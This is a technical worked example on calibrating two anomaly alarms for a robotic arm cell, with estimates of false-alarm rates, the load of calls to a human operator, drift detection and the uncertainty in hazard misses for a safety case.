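The developer spends about seven hours collecting 1,000 successes and uses them to calibrate both alarms. The general alarm slows the arm while a second camera checks the scene, and calls a person if the check confirms the problem. The hazard alarm uses force sensors and stops the arm at once. The general alarm's detection rate and the check's error rates are the same as those assumed earlier.

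| | General alarm | Hazard alarm |
|---|---|---|
| α | 5% | 0.5% |
| Threshold | 951st lowest of 1,000 peaks | 996th lowest of 1,000 peaks |
| False alarms per day | 119 | 12 |
| Real alarms per day | 22 | Unknown; at most 0.24 hazards |
| False calls to a person per day | 12, after the check | 12 |
| Real calls to a person per day | 20 or 21, after the check | Unknown |

The person gets about 44 calls a day, or 2.8 an hour, plus any calls for harmless failures that only the hazard alarm detects. At two minutes each, the 44 calls take about an hour and a half a day. One person could look after two such cells and stay just under six calls an hour. The arm also slows down about 140 times a day, which adds up to 12 minutes if each check takes five seconds.

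These rates are averages, and this calibration set may give different ones. The middle 90% of possible rates is 93 to 147 false alarms a day for the general alarm and 5 to 22 for the hazard alarm. The hazard alarm's range is proportionally much wider because only five of the 1,000 peaks lie at or above its threshold.

After each shift, a slower program could score the full recordings of rollouts that raised no alarm. It should use a different score from the general alarm's, because the failures left in this group are the ones that alarm missed. These failures make up only about 0.1% of the group, so even allowing half of the new alarms to be false requires about 1,900 calibration successes that raised no general alarm. The cell produces that many in a day.

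The operator also needs to know when the calibration no longer fits. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a running product that starts at 1. After each rollout, the operator multiplies it by 0.5 divided by the square root of the p-value. A p-value of 1% multiplies the product by five, and one of 100% halves it. Under ideal assumptions, if conditions stay the same, the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. A fixed calibration set doesn't fully meet those assumptions, so reaching 100 is a reason to investigate, not proof of a change.

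If conditions have changed, the developer can give more weight to calibration rollouts that resemble the new conditions. Reweighting can't help with boxes or lighting that the calibration set never included, so the developer needs to collect new successful rollouts for those.

The second check's error rates are uncertain until someone reviews the 108 alarms it dismisses each day. About one of these should be a real failure. If reviewers find 20 or more real failures in ten days, instead of the expected 11, the check is probably dismissing more of them than planned.

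The largest unknown is how many hazards the hazard alarm misses. Even if it caught every one, the cell would take about four months to produce the 29 hazards needed to show a miss rate below 10%. Until the developer has better evidence, they should keep the fence and assume in the safety case that the alarm misses every hazard.
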